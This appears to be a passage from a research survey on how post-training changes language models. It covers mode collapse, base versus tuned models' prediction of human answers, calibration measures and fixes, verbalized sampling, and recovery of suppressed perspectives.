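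The paper's second step comes from reinforcement learning, where the value of a state $s$ depends on the reward for the best action $a$ and on the states that may follow:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Planning is pointless if the agent's actions don't affect the next state $s'$. When the agent can choose the next state exactly, adding randomness can't improve its results. A language model's next states include its own later tokens, so random sampling makes its plans harder to carry out.

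Suppose an answer opening with "There are three reasons" scores 10 if three good reasons follow and 0 if they don't, while a vaguer opening scores 6 whatever follows. If the model supplies the reasons half the time, the specific opening averages only 5, so the model should choose the vague one. If it supplies them 90 per cent of the time, the specific opening averages 9 and is the better choice. The model can therefore score higher by making its own continuation more predictable, whereas a text predictor has to keep all the uncertainty of the documents it predicts. The paper infers that under "fixed capacity" there must be some trade-off between the two.

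The first part of this argument is convincing. A model that writes long answers should be able to predict its own text as it writes. But it doesn't follow that the model must predict other people's text badly. A chess player who always opens with the same move can still estimate how often other people play it. The inference depends on the two skills competing for capacity in the network, and the paper neither measures capacity nor proves that they compete. Anchor spans don't require this explanation either, because the RLHF objective already favours high-scoring answers whether or not they make planning easier.

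*General agents contain world models* (2025) provides theoretical evidence on the other side. It proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an observer could reconstruct from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the proof's assumptions that the agent can observe the whole environment and that its choices are deterministic. Both papers use "world model" in the reinforcement-learning sense, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still be bad at predicting how a stranger will end a sentence. Even so, acting and predicting evidently do not conflict in general.

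### Predicting what people answer and choose

Surveys and games test how well a model simulates speakers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared the answers of four base models and five models tuned on human feedback with those of people in the United States. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite it as evidence that RLHF collapses opinions towards particular groups. They also cite a later study, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), as finding that tuned models predict opinions far worse than base models when the prompt contains no examples. That study found that training on the full spread of survey answers works much better than training on the most common answer alone.

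Shapira and colleagues compared how well the base and tuned models in 120 pairs predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. For each decision, they read the model's probabilities for words such as "accept" and "reject" and correlated these with what people did. The table shows the number of pairs in which each version predicted better, excluding pairs with unusable predictions.

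| Game | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller who may lie | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |

The base models still won about five times as often as the tuned models when both received the same plain text, and when both received the tuned model's chat format. Prompting the tuned models to predict what a human would do did not help them either. With that prompt, the base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

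The result reversed for simpler decisions. Tuned models predicted people's choices better than base models about four times as often as the reverse in games played once, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a normative bias, meaning that tuned models predict that people will behave as they should. In the one-off games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, which people also tended to follow. Over many rounds, people retaliate and hold grudges, which the tuned models predicted less well. The bias is a better explanation than overconfidence alone, which would not make tuned models better at predicting the simpler decisions.

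Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found a similar reversal in 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas and other questions. They compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models on a scale where 0 is no better than a uniform guess and 100 is a perfect match. Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points where people agreed. The benefit disappeared once the entropy of people's answers reached about 80 per cent of the maximum, or a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. On more divided questions, tuning made the predictions worse.

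Tuned models nevertheless had the highest scores overall. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8, while the best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9. Part of this gap comes from model size and part from how the predictions were collected. Hu and colleagues read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state a distribution in words, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". They had found that tuned models predict much better this way. Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities for both kinds of model, which may have understated how well the tuned models could predict.

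*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that base models gave far more invalid survey answers than tuned models, even when the prompt asked for the number of an option. Most of these scores don't reflect this weakness, because researchers usually discard the probability on invalid answers and rescale the rest. A base model can therefore outscore a tuned model with predictions that would need a lot of cleaning before anyone could use them.

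### Spectrum Tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn from examples in its prompt what a source will produce next. They call this ability in-context steerability. For example, the model might see several of one person's survey answers and have to predict the next. It should start with a broad range of expectations and narrow them to fit that person as it sees more answers.

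They assembled more than 90 such tasks and compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and kept the best result. On tasks with free-text answers, the tuned version had higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and lower loss in only 2. On eight general-ability benchmarks, which also used examples in the prompt, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Examples could still elicit the tuned models' knowledge, so general forgetting does not explain their higher loss on the other tasks.

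Tuning can raise a model's loss on a task while barely changing its accuracy. When Qwen predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy was 41.1 per cent before tuning and 40.6 per cent after, but its loss rose from 1.74 to 4.35. The typical probability it assigned to a person's actual answer therefore fell from about 18 per cent to 1.3 per cent. The tuned model assigned almost no probability to answers other than its first guess.

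Sorensen and colleagues also gave the models seven sets of questions without examples and compared the models' probabilities with the true distribution of answers. They state that tuned models were further from the true distribution than base models on every task. Their figures support this in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception is a synthetic task about random draws, on which tuning improved Llama.

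Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is SFT on different data. Each training sequence contains a description of a source followed by many of its outputs in random order, and the loss covers only the outputs. On the first output, the model does best by matching the whole range of answers that fit the description. On later outputs, it does better by also updating on the earlier ones. The team usually started from a base model but also tried a tuned one. The table gives averages over the three model families.

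| | Base | Tuned | Spectrum Tuning from base | Spectrum Tuning from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text loss (Spectrum Tuning from base = 1) | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Divergence from true answer distributions | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid answers in 100 samples, no examples | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |

After training on about 39,000 sequences, the tuned models performed nearly as well as the base models, so ordinary tuning had not made these skills hard to acquire. It is less clear whether the tuned models still had the skills in a hidden form. The base models also improved a great deal on the last measure, so the training taught something new and did not only undo damage.

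### One set of weights or one way of answering

The acting–predicting trade-off could apply to a model's weights as a whole, so that a good assistant must be a poor predictor however it is queried, or only to the way an assistant normally answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* supports the narrower reading. The researchers gave GPT-4o 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When it answered as 100 different people, one at a time, its combined answers misplaced 46 per cent of the probability. When asked in a single prompt what share of the population would choose each option, it misplaced only 22 per cent.

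The weights were the same both times, so the model had information about the spread of opinion that did not show in its individual answers. Describing the spread was more accurate even on the 25 questions the model described worst, with an error of 34 per cent, against 49 per cent when it answered as individuals. The same paper's tests with artificial targets are weaker evidence on this point, because the prompt stated the distribution, such as 70/30, and the model could copy it.

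Tuning made these models worse at sampling from target distributions, but further training on text prediction did not. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions of additional tokens without instruction data, sampled about as well as its base model, with an average error of 17 per cent against 20. The instruction-tuned version of that base model had an error of 54 per cent. For OLMo 2, the error rose at every stage of post-training, from 24 per cent in the base model to 32 after SFT, 41 after DPO and 44 after RLVR.

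However, stating the distribution of survey answers is much easier than predicting arbitrary text, and there is little evidence that the narrower reading holds for arbitrary text. Tuned models still did worse than their base models when prompts asked them to predict human behaviour, and when they were given the best of three formats. Tuned Llama 2 and OLMo still did worse even after more training on the target text. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that giving the best single answer may conflict so much with covering a whole distribution that developers will need separate models.

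These experiments mostly involved training for one goal and then the other, so the later training may have overwritten the earlier. A better test of the capacity argument would train networks of several sizes, each on both goals at once, with a marker in the prompt to select the goal. If capacity were the limit, each network's perplexity when predicting text should be higher than a base model's, and the gap should shrink as network size increases.

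## Calibration before and after tuning

When Qwen predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey, tuning hardly changed how often its first guess was right, but it made the model far too confident in that guess. The same can happen on questions with one correct answer, where calibration is easier to check. A model is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

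### Expected calibration error

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert a_m - c_m\rvert$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $m$, where the accuracy is $a_m$ and the average confidence $c_m$. For example, 100 answers might fall into three bins:

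| Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 30 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 30 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.3 × 15 = 11 points, usually written as 0.11. This model is overconfident in every bin.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right on 60 per cent of questions and always reports 60 per cent confidence has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information and 1 if it separates right from wrong perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can have a high AUROC and still be badly overconfident.

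### Three ways to read confidence

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Canberra". One measure of its confidence is the probability of the tokens in the answer. This measure works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but it underestimates confidence on open questions, because the probability is split among wordings such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". The first wording may have a probability of 30 per cent even if the model puts 80 per cent on the city being Canberra.

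Sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning avoids this problem. If 40 out of 50 answers are Canberra and 10 are Sydney, the measured confidence in Canberra is 80 per cent. But mode collapse can distort this measure, since a model that always repeats the same mistake gets a confidence of 100 per cent.

The third option is to ask the model how sure it is, and it may write that it is 95 per cent sure. This number is part of the model's output, with a probability of its own. It need not match either of the other two, and training can improve one of the three while making another worse.

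### Sharpening an 80 per cent belief

Suppose a calibrated base model gives one answer a probability of 80 per cent and the only alternative 20 per cent. Tuning then raises both probabilities to the fifth power and rescales them to sum to one. Raters' bias towards familiar text could have this effect. The odds rise from 4:1 to 1,024:1, and the model's confidence rises to 99.9 per cent. On questions like this one, the tuned model picks the same answer as before and is still right 80 per cent of the time, but its ECE rises from 0 to 0.2 and its average loss from 0.50 to 1.39.

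If tuning had raised every probability to the fifth power, a temperature of 5 would restore all the original probabilities. The table shows what happens when the exponent varies.

| Original confidence | Exponent | After tuning | After a temperature of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 88% | 60% |
| 60% | 17 | 99.9% | 80% |

The tuned model reports 99.9 per cent confidence in both the first and last rows, although it is right 80 per cent of the time in one and 60 per cent in the other. No correction that uses only the reported confidence can separate the two cases. If the two kinds of question are equally common, relabelling every 99.9 per cent as 70 per cent would bring the ECE to zero, but it would not recover the difference between the stronger and weaker belief. That would take other information, such as the text of the question or the model's internal activity.

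### The early evidence

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's calibration on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, before and after post-training. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the tuned model's calibration was clearly worse. Yet the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of exams. OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, so readers can't tell from the plots which stage of post-training worsened calibration.

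Some months earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) had studied calibration in Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters. The larger base models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and examples in the prompt improved their calibration. But calibration depended heavily on the question's format. The prompt had to list the options with letters beside them, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because even the largest model tended not to choose it.

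Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they called a quick experiment on versions tuned with RLHF. These looked badly miscalibrated at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests, so the sharpening must have been fairly even, at least across those questions. It was also milder than in the example above, since an exponent of 2.5 turns an 80 per cent belief into 97 per cent. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change could not repair.

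A temperature correction that works for reading probabilities off a multiple-choice question may be useless for generating text. In text generation, a high temperature can let a tail of 50,000 nonsensical tokens dominate, whereas a choice among a few lettered options has no such tail. This difference may explain why janus found that raising the temperature did not undo mode collapse in text-davinci-002.

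Later work suggests that one temperature is often not enough. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a small predictor to choose a temperature for each token, because the shift in calibration after RLHF varies. On three benchmarks, this improved calibration by 10 to 50 per cent or more over earlier correction methods. The gain is evidence that sharpening is uneven, and it shows that some of the unevenness can be predicted from the text.

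### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

Pretraining rewards good probabilities for tokens, so it is not obvious why a base model's confidence in an idea, summed over all its wordings, should also be accurate. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation and tests it in more than 650 experiments.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their argument with a miscalibrated model. Suppose that when it puts 70 per cent of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is right only 60 per cent of the time. A simple rule that reduced the probability of every wording of that meaning until they added up to 60 per cent would lower the model's loss by about 0.023 nats per question. Pretraining searches for improvements like this, so a well-trained base model should already have found it. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in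 this sense exactly when no rule of this type can lower its loss.

To apply such a rule, the model has to adjust its first token, before it has settled on an answer. It therefore needs an internal estimate of how likely it is to end up saying "Canberra" in one form or another, but not of whether Canberra is correct. The theory predicts good calibration where this estimate is easy to make, as with trivia, but makes no such prediction where the model has to work the answer out first. The argument is not fully proven, because it assumes that pretraining finds all the easy reductions in loss, and this assumption has only partial mathematical support.

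The experiments used base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, on two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, because they gave fewer right answers but were also less confident.

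The team also tested the proposed mechanism by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of a Qwen2.5 model's answers to grade-school math problems. The training needed no information about which answers were correct. Models whose answers the add-on could predict well were also better calibrated, which fits the theory.

Chain of thought made base models underconfident on mathematics, so they were no longer well calibrated. If 30 out of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the rest make different mistakes, the model's confidence in that answer is only 60 per cent, but on easy problems the most common answer was almost always right. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with a tuned model that reasons first would therefore mix the effect of chain of thought with the effect of tuning.

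### Which kinds of tuning break it

The explanation depends on the next-token loss. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should preserve calibration on questions like those in its data. RLHF, DPO and RLVR use different objectives, so the explanation gives no reason to expect a model to stay calibrated after them, but doesn't rule it out.

The results broadly agree. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, where the researchers could compare stages, the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the version that had also been through DPO, which was badly miscalibrated. The paper's abstract states that reinforcement-learning tuning "systematically breaks" calibration. The main text makes the weaker claim that it can do so, which is what results from a single family and a mixed set of tuned models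 support. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), DPO also had the worst calibration of the four methods compared.

Tuning can affect calibration and variety differently. In the Olmo 3 models, SFT on answers from two teachers removed most of the variety. In the Mistral family, SFT harmed calibration much less than DPO did. These results come from different models and tasks, but they don't contradict each other, because a model can learn to write in one style and still assign sensible probabilities to Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia.

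Some evidence contradicts this pattern. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base versions, with all three confidence measures tested and at every model size. Higher accuracy can lower an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence doesn't change, but that alone would not improve AUROC. Unfamiliar question formats may also have worsened the base models' results, as they did in Anthropic's tests. Either way, post-training does not harm calibration in every model.

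A base model can help repair calibration that tuning has damaged. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a base model's confidence to adjust a tuned model's, without knowing which answers are right. On medical exam questions, the method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a Llama 3.1 8B model tuned with SFT and DPO from 25.2 to 5.4 per cent. It reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 to 7.0 per cent using the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. Because Gemma is not the model that OpenAI tuned to make GPT-4o, the added uncertainty came from outside, and the result cannot show that GPT-4o still had its own.

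### Calibration under RLVR

RLVR rewards a model for correct answers but not for admitting doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects Qwen3-8B when it is trained on mathematics with GRPO. The table gives averages over five sets of competition and other mathematics problems. The starting model was already post-trained, so the changes come from further RLVR.

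| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated in words, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated in words, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

The paper describes severe damage to calibration, yet ECE fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence. Ma and colleagues note that this can happen simply because accuracy rises. If a model is always 95 per cent confident, its ECE falls by 11 points when its accuracy rises by 11. They therefore also report a measure limited to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Some reported values exceed the ECE, which the paper's formula does not allow, so the researchers presumably averaged over the overconfident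 bins alone.

AUROC fell for both, which is the clearer loss. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Part of the drop might come from the changed mix of questions, since the errors that remain after training may be harder to spot.

Ma and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. A model's correct answers tend to be the ones it is more confident in, so making them more likely also raises its average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, calibration requires lowering that average. Their method, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer first, then a confidence figure. The reward for correctness changes only how the model writes the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward changes only how it writes the confidence figure.

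The confidence reward depends on how close the model's stated confidence is to a target, which combines whether this answer was right with the share of eight answers to the same problem that were right. Suppose five of the eight are right and the two parts count equally. The target is then 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. Because the penalty is the absolute distance from the target, a model that cannot tell which of its answers are right does best by always stating 0.81, although only 62.5 per cent of them are right. In theory this encourages some overconfidence, but in the tests the mixed target gave a lower ECE (0.128) than the group's share alone (0.209).

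DCPO's ECE of 0.128 is 71 per cent lower than the 0.435 for the original model's stated confidence, and its accuracy was 60.8 per cent, as high as with ordinary GRPO. On programming tasks, DCPO lowered the ECE from 0.287 to 0.175 at the same accuracy. An earlier method, RLCR, which puts correctness and calibration into a single reward, had already lowered the ECE on mathematics to 0.139, so DCPO's advantage is mostly in accuracy, where RLCR reached 56.5 per cent. That is only about a point below GRPO when the GRPO model also had to state its confidence. This suggests that the conflict lowers accuracy less on average than the paper implies, although the gap on one competition, AIME 2024, was 7 points. All of these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters.

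### Good rankings with poor probabilities

A badly calibrated model may still know as much as it did before tuning. GPT-4, for example, chose the right option as often after tuning as before. If tuning sharpens the probabilities evenly, the model's top answer to each question stays the same, and so do the questions it is surest about, so accuracy and AUROC are preserved. The probabilities no longer reflect the model's uncertainty, but in this case rescaling them with a single number is enough to correct them.

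A fall in AUROC is more serious, because no rescaling of the confidences can reverse it. But it applies only to the method used to read the model's confidence. On AIME 2024, the GRPO model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.556, while the DCPO model's had 0.914. Something in the problems or in the model's working still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the model could learn to report it. This does not prove that the original uncertainty survived, because DCPO trains on problems with known solutions, and the model may have learned which types of problem it usually gets wrong.

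### Can stated confidence replace the probabilities?

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave in words were substantially better calibrated than their token probabilities, even after a temperature correction. Ma and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, where stated confidence had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than token probabilities before and after RLVR. Stated confidence that is reliable in one model therefore may not be in another.

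Preference tuning may also change how a model expresses certainty in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain answers an average score of 4.0, answers with a phrase expressing certainty 0.8, and answers with a phrase expressing doubt −1.9. If the scores have the same meaning as those of InstructGPT's reward model, the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful answers means a 99.7 per cent chance that a person prefers the plain one. Training against such a reward would teach a model to leave out the "probably" that Christiano wanted an assistant to say. The paper also found that language models were more likely to produce confident phrases than doubtful ones even at the highest temperatures, so correcting the token probabilities would not correct the wording.

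Hedged wording changes whether people rely on an answer. In the paper's test, people relied on plainly worded answers 86 per cent of the time and on answers that expressed doubt only about 10 per cent of the time. People will therefore trust a model that never hedges more than its accuracy justifies.

Kadavath and colleagues showed a base model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and read the probability the model assigned to "True". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50 per cent and poorly calibrated, but with 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated. It also became more informative when they first showed the model several of its other attempts at the question, at least for short answers.

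They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the final word of a passage. Training on LAMBADA as well raised the LAMBADA score to 0.85. So a model can learn to give useful confidence estimates, but they may fail on kinds of questions missing from the training.

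A model can also score well on such a test by judging which questions are hard in general, without drawing on what it knows itself. To check for this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so part of the estimate, apparently a small part, was specific to the model.

Even an accurate confidence figure doesn't show how the model distributes the remaining probability. A model that answers "Canberra, 80 per cent" might put the other 20 per cent on Sydney or spread it over ten other cities. To find out, the user has to ask for the alternatives too, or sample them from a model that still produces them.

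## Whether the lost outputs are erased or only harder to elicit

Suppose that a base model writes both rhymed and unrhymed poems, and that its tuned version rhymes every time. What has become of the unrhymed poems depends on what it takes to get one:

- The tuned model writes an unrhymed poem when a user asks for one. The output is still available, and only the default has changed.
- The tuned model writes one only after special prompting, such as a page of examples, or after a little more training. The output is recoverable.
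- Nothing anyone tries produces one. Tuning may have erased the output.

A researcher can show that an output is available by getting it with an ordinary prompt. Showing that a lost output can be recovered is harder, because examples and extra training can also teach a model something it never knew. Researchers can test the model on subjects that the extra training left out, and compare how much training it needs with how much a model without the skill needs. If the tuned model learns much faster, some of the skill probably survived.

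Erasure is the hardest to establish, because a failed prompt rules out only that prompt. A small change of wording got text-davinci-002 to give straight answers to "Are bugs real?". Taking more samples helps only up to a point, because a language model gives every token a probability above zero. If n independent samples all fail, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the output's probability is below about 3/n, or 0.3 per cent after 1,000 failures. Failed retraining is stronger evidence of erasure than failed prompting, though different data or more of it might have worked.

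### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, the prompting method that Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, tests whether the lost outputs can be recovered without training. The user asks the model to sample five responses at random from the full distribution and to give a numeric probability for each. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

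In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, by embedding distance, as asking for one answer at a time. When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model kept writing about a woman called Elara who had left her partner. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed at his turntables. People also noticed the difference when they rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

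| | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Zhang and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45 per cent. With direct prompting, the score was 21 per cent after SFT and 11 per cent after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed at about 30 per cent. Changing only the prompt therefore recovered more than half of the diversity lost by the end of DPO.

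A model's diversity score can rise without the model recovering the base model's distribution. Suppose a model answers every request with the same five jokes. Six requests then give 30 jokes, and only 17 per cent of the pairs are identical, compared with 100 per cent if the model tells one joke 30 times. The score would rise sharply, although the model had only replaced one fixed joke with a fixed list of five. Zhang and colleagues' own theory is that different prompts collapse to different modes, and that the mode for their prompt is a varied set. Their best evidence that this set resembles the base model's distribution comes from asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states. The probabilities it stated, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. However, a model could come fairly close just by knowing which states are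 large.

Asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for a list, as the ratings for jokes suggest. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities after the plain request and 78 per cent after the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92 and 89 per cent. With either prompt, the models could produce many answers that they rarely gave when asked for one.

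The extra variety was also useful. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions each and trained smaller models on them. Without this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8 per cent on three mathematics tests. Training on the repetitive questions from direct prompting lowered the average to 30.6 per cent, while questions from plain lists raised it to 34.3 per cent and questions from the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5 per cent.

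### Training models toward one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately narrowed models' outputs and then tried to reverse the narrowing. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable actions to choose from, at opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism. Another concerns uncertainty, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

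For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, which makes twelve runs. They did this with SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and repeated it with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama. They held out all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

They distinguish a model's default from its steerability, which is its ability to adopt a perspective when the prompt asks for it. Default collapse is the share of questions on which the model picks the trained side when the prompt names no perspective. A question counts towards steerability only if the model can answer from both sides when instructed to. The table shows Llama's averages over the twelve runs. The last row is for a further test, and the last column is for a second round of training.

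| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The results were almost the same for work and family, which the training did not cover. The models had therefore learned to favour one side of a value even on questions they had not seen.

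A model's default behaviour can collapse onto one option while the other remains available. After DPO training, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time at every KL coefficient (β) Dierking and colleagues tried. But its steerability stayed above 80 per cent at β = 2 and fell below 25 per cent at β = 0.05. The two models would have looked about equally collapsed in a test of default behaviour alone.

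The RLHF results are less consistent. The default rose from 52 per cent at β = 0.2 to 92 per cent at β = 0.001, and steerability on the two-way questions fell faster when β was small. But when the models answered in their own words, the loss of steerability depended on the length of training, and some runs with the weakest optimisation ended up the least steerable. Disagreement among raters did little to prevent collapse. At β = 0.001, the default collapsed as fully when a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other side as when the labels were unanimous. It still reached 70 per cent when 45 per cent of the labels favoured the other side.

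Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, and they do not present it as representative of deployed assistants, whose developers train for many goals at once. They also ran each configuration only once. Their experiments show what pressure toward one perspective can do to a model, but they do not measure how steerable current assistants are.

### "Can't" and "won't"

A model that ignores an instruction to answer as a collectivist may be unable to tell which answer is the collectivist one. Dierking and colleagues call this a "can't" failure. In a "won't" failure, the model can tell but gives the trained answer anyway. To distinguish these failures, they described one side to the model and asked which of the two answers matched it. They counted a question as recognised if the model chose correctly for both sides.

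Dierking and colleagues found that recognition and steerability fell together. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the matching answer. Only a smaller group showed the pattern of a "won't" failure, in which the model recognises the answer but steering still fails.

The recognition test may exaggerate the "can't" failures. A model guessing at random would choose correctly for both sides on about 25 per cent of questions, but the collapsed Llama models did so on only 11 per cent. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models often picked the trained side's answer even when asked which answer fitted the other side. SFT had trained them to pick that answer well over a thousand times, in prompts that also listed two answers. A model with so strong a habit would fail the test even if it could still tell the sides apart.

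The free-text answers also suggest that training greatly weakened Llama's ability to express the view it was trained against, but did not remove it. An AI judge rated the answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 means that the answer fully takes the requested side. Before training, Llama averaged 6.3. Late in training, when it followed both instructions on fewer than 1 per cent of the two-way questions, it still averaged 4.9 when told to argue for the side it had been trained against.

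### Recovery through recognition training

Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama models further, using only recognition questions for both sides and no instructions to adopt a perspective. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent after a few updates, while the models mostly kept their trained default. In free text, the models followed instructions for either side slightly better than before any of the training.

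This evidence suggests that the opposing perspective was recoverable. Steerability returned to 93 per cent or more on work and family, so the models had not simply memorised answers to the training questions. But the recovery was imperfect, as the default fell to 35 per cent in one of the twelve runs and 13 per cent of the free-text answers were no longer valid attempts at the question.

It is less clear that the ability was there all along. Dierking and colleagues note that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the gain may partly come from practice on a closely related task. The trained models were also better at recognition than the original Llama (94 per cent against 76), so the training added something new.

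A smaller experiment with Pew opinion surveys shows the same problem more clearly. It used the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the two sides. The original model recognised both groups' answers on only 13 per cent of the questions, but after recognition training, the collapsed models did so on 64 per cent. The training clearly produced an ability that the original model had hardly shown. Fast improvement therefore can't prove that an ability survived unless we also know how fast a model without it would learn.

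### Stance-distribution matching

Recognition training makes the other side available on request but leaves the default one-sided. To change the default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and the training objective gains a second penalty, of weight λ, for departing from those shares. If ordinary RLHF would give perspective $s$ a share of $p(s)$ and the target is $q(s)$, the optimum for a single prompt is

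$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}$$

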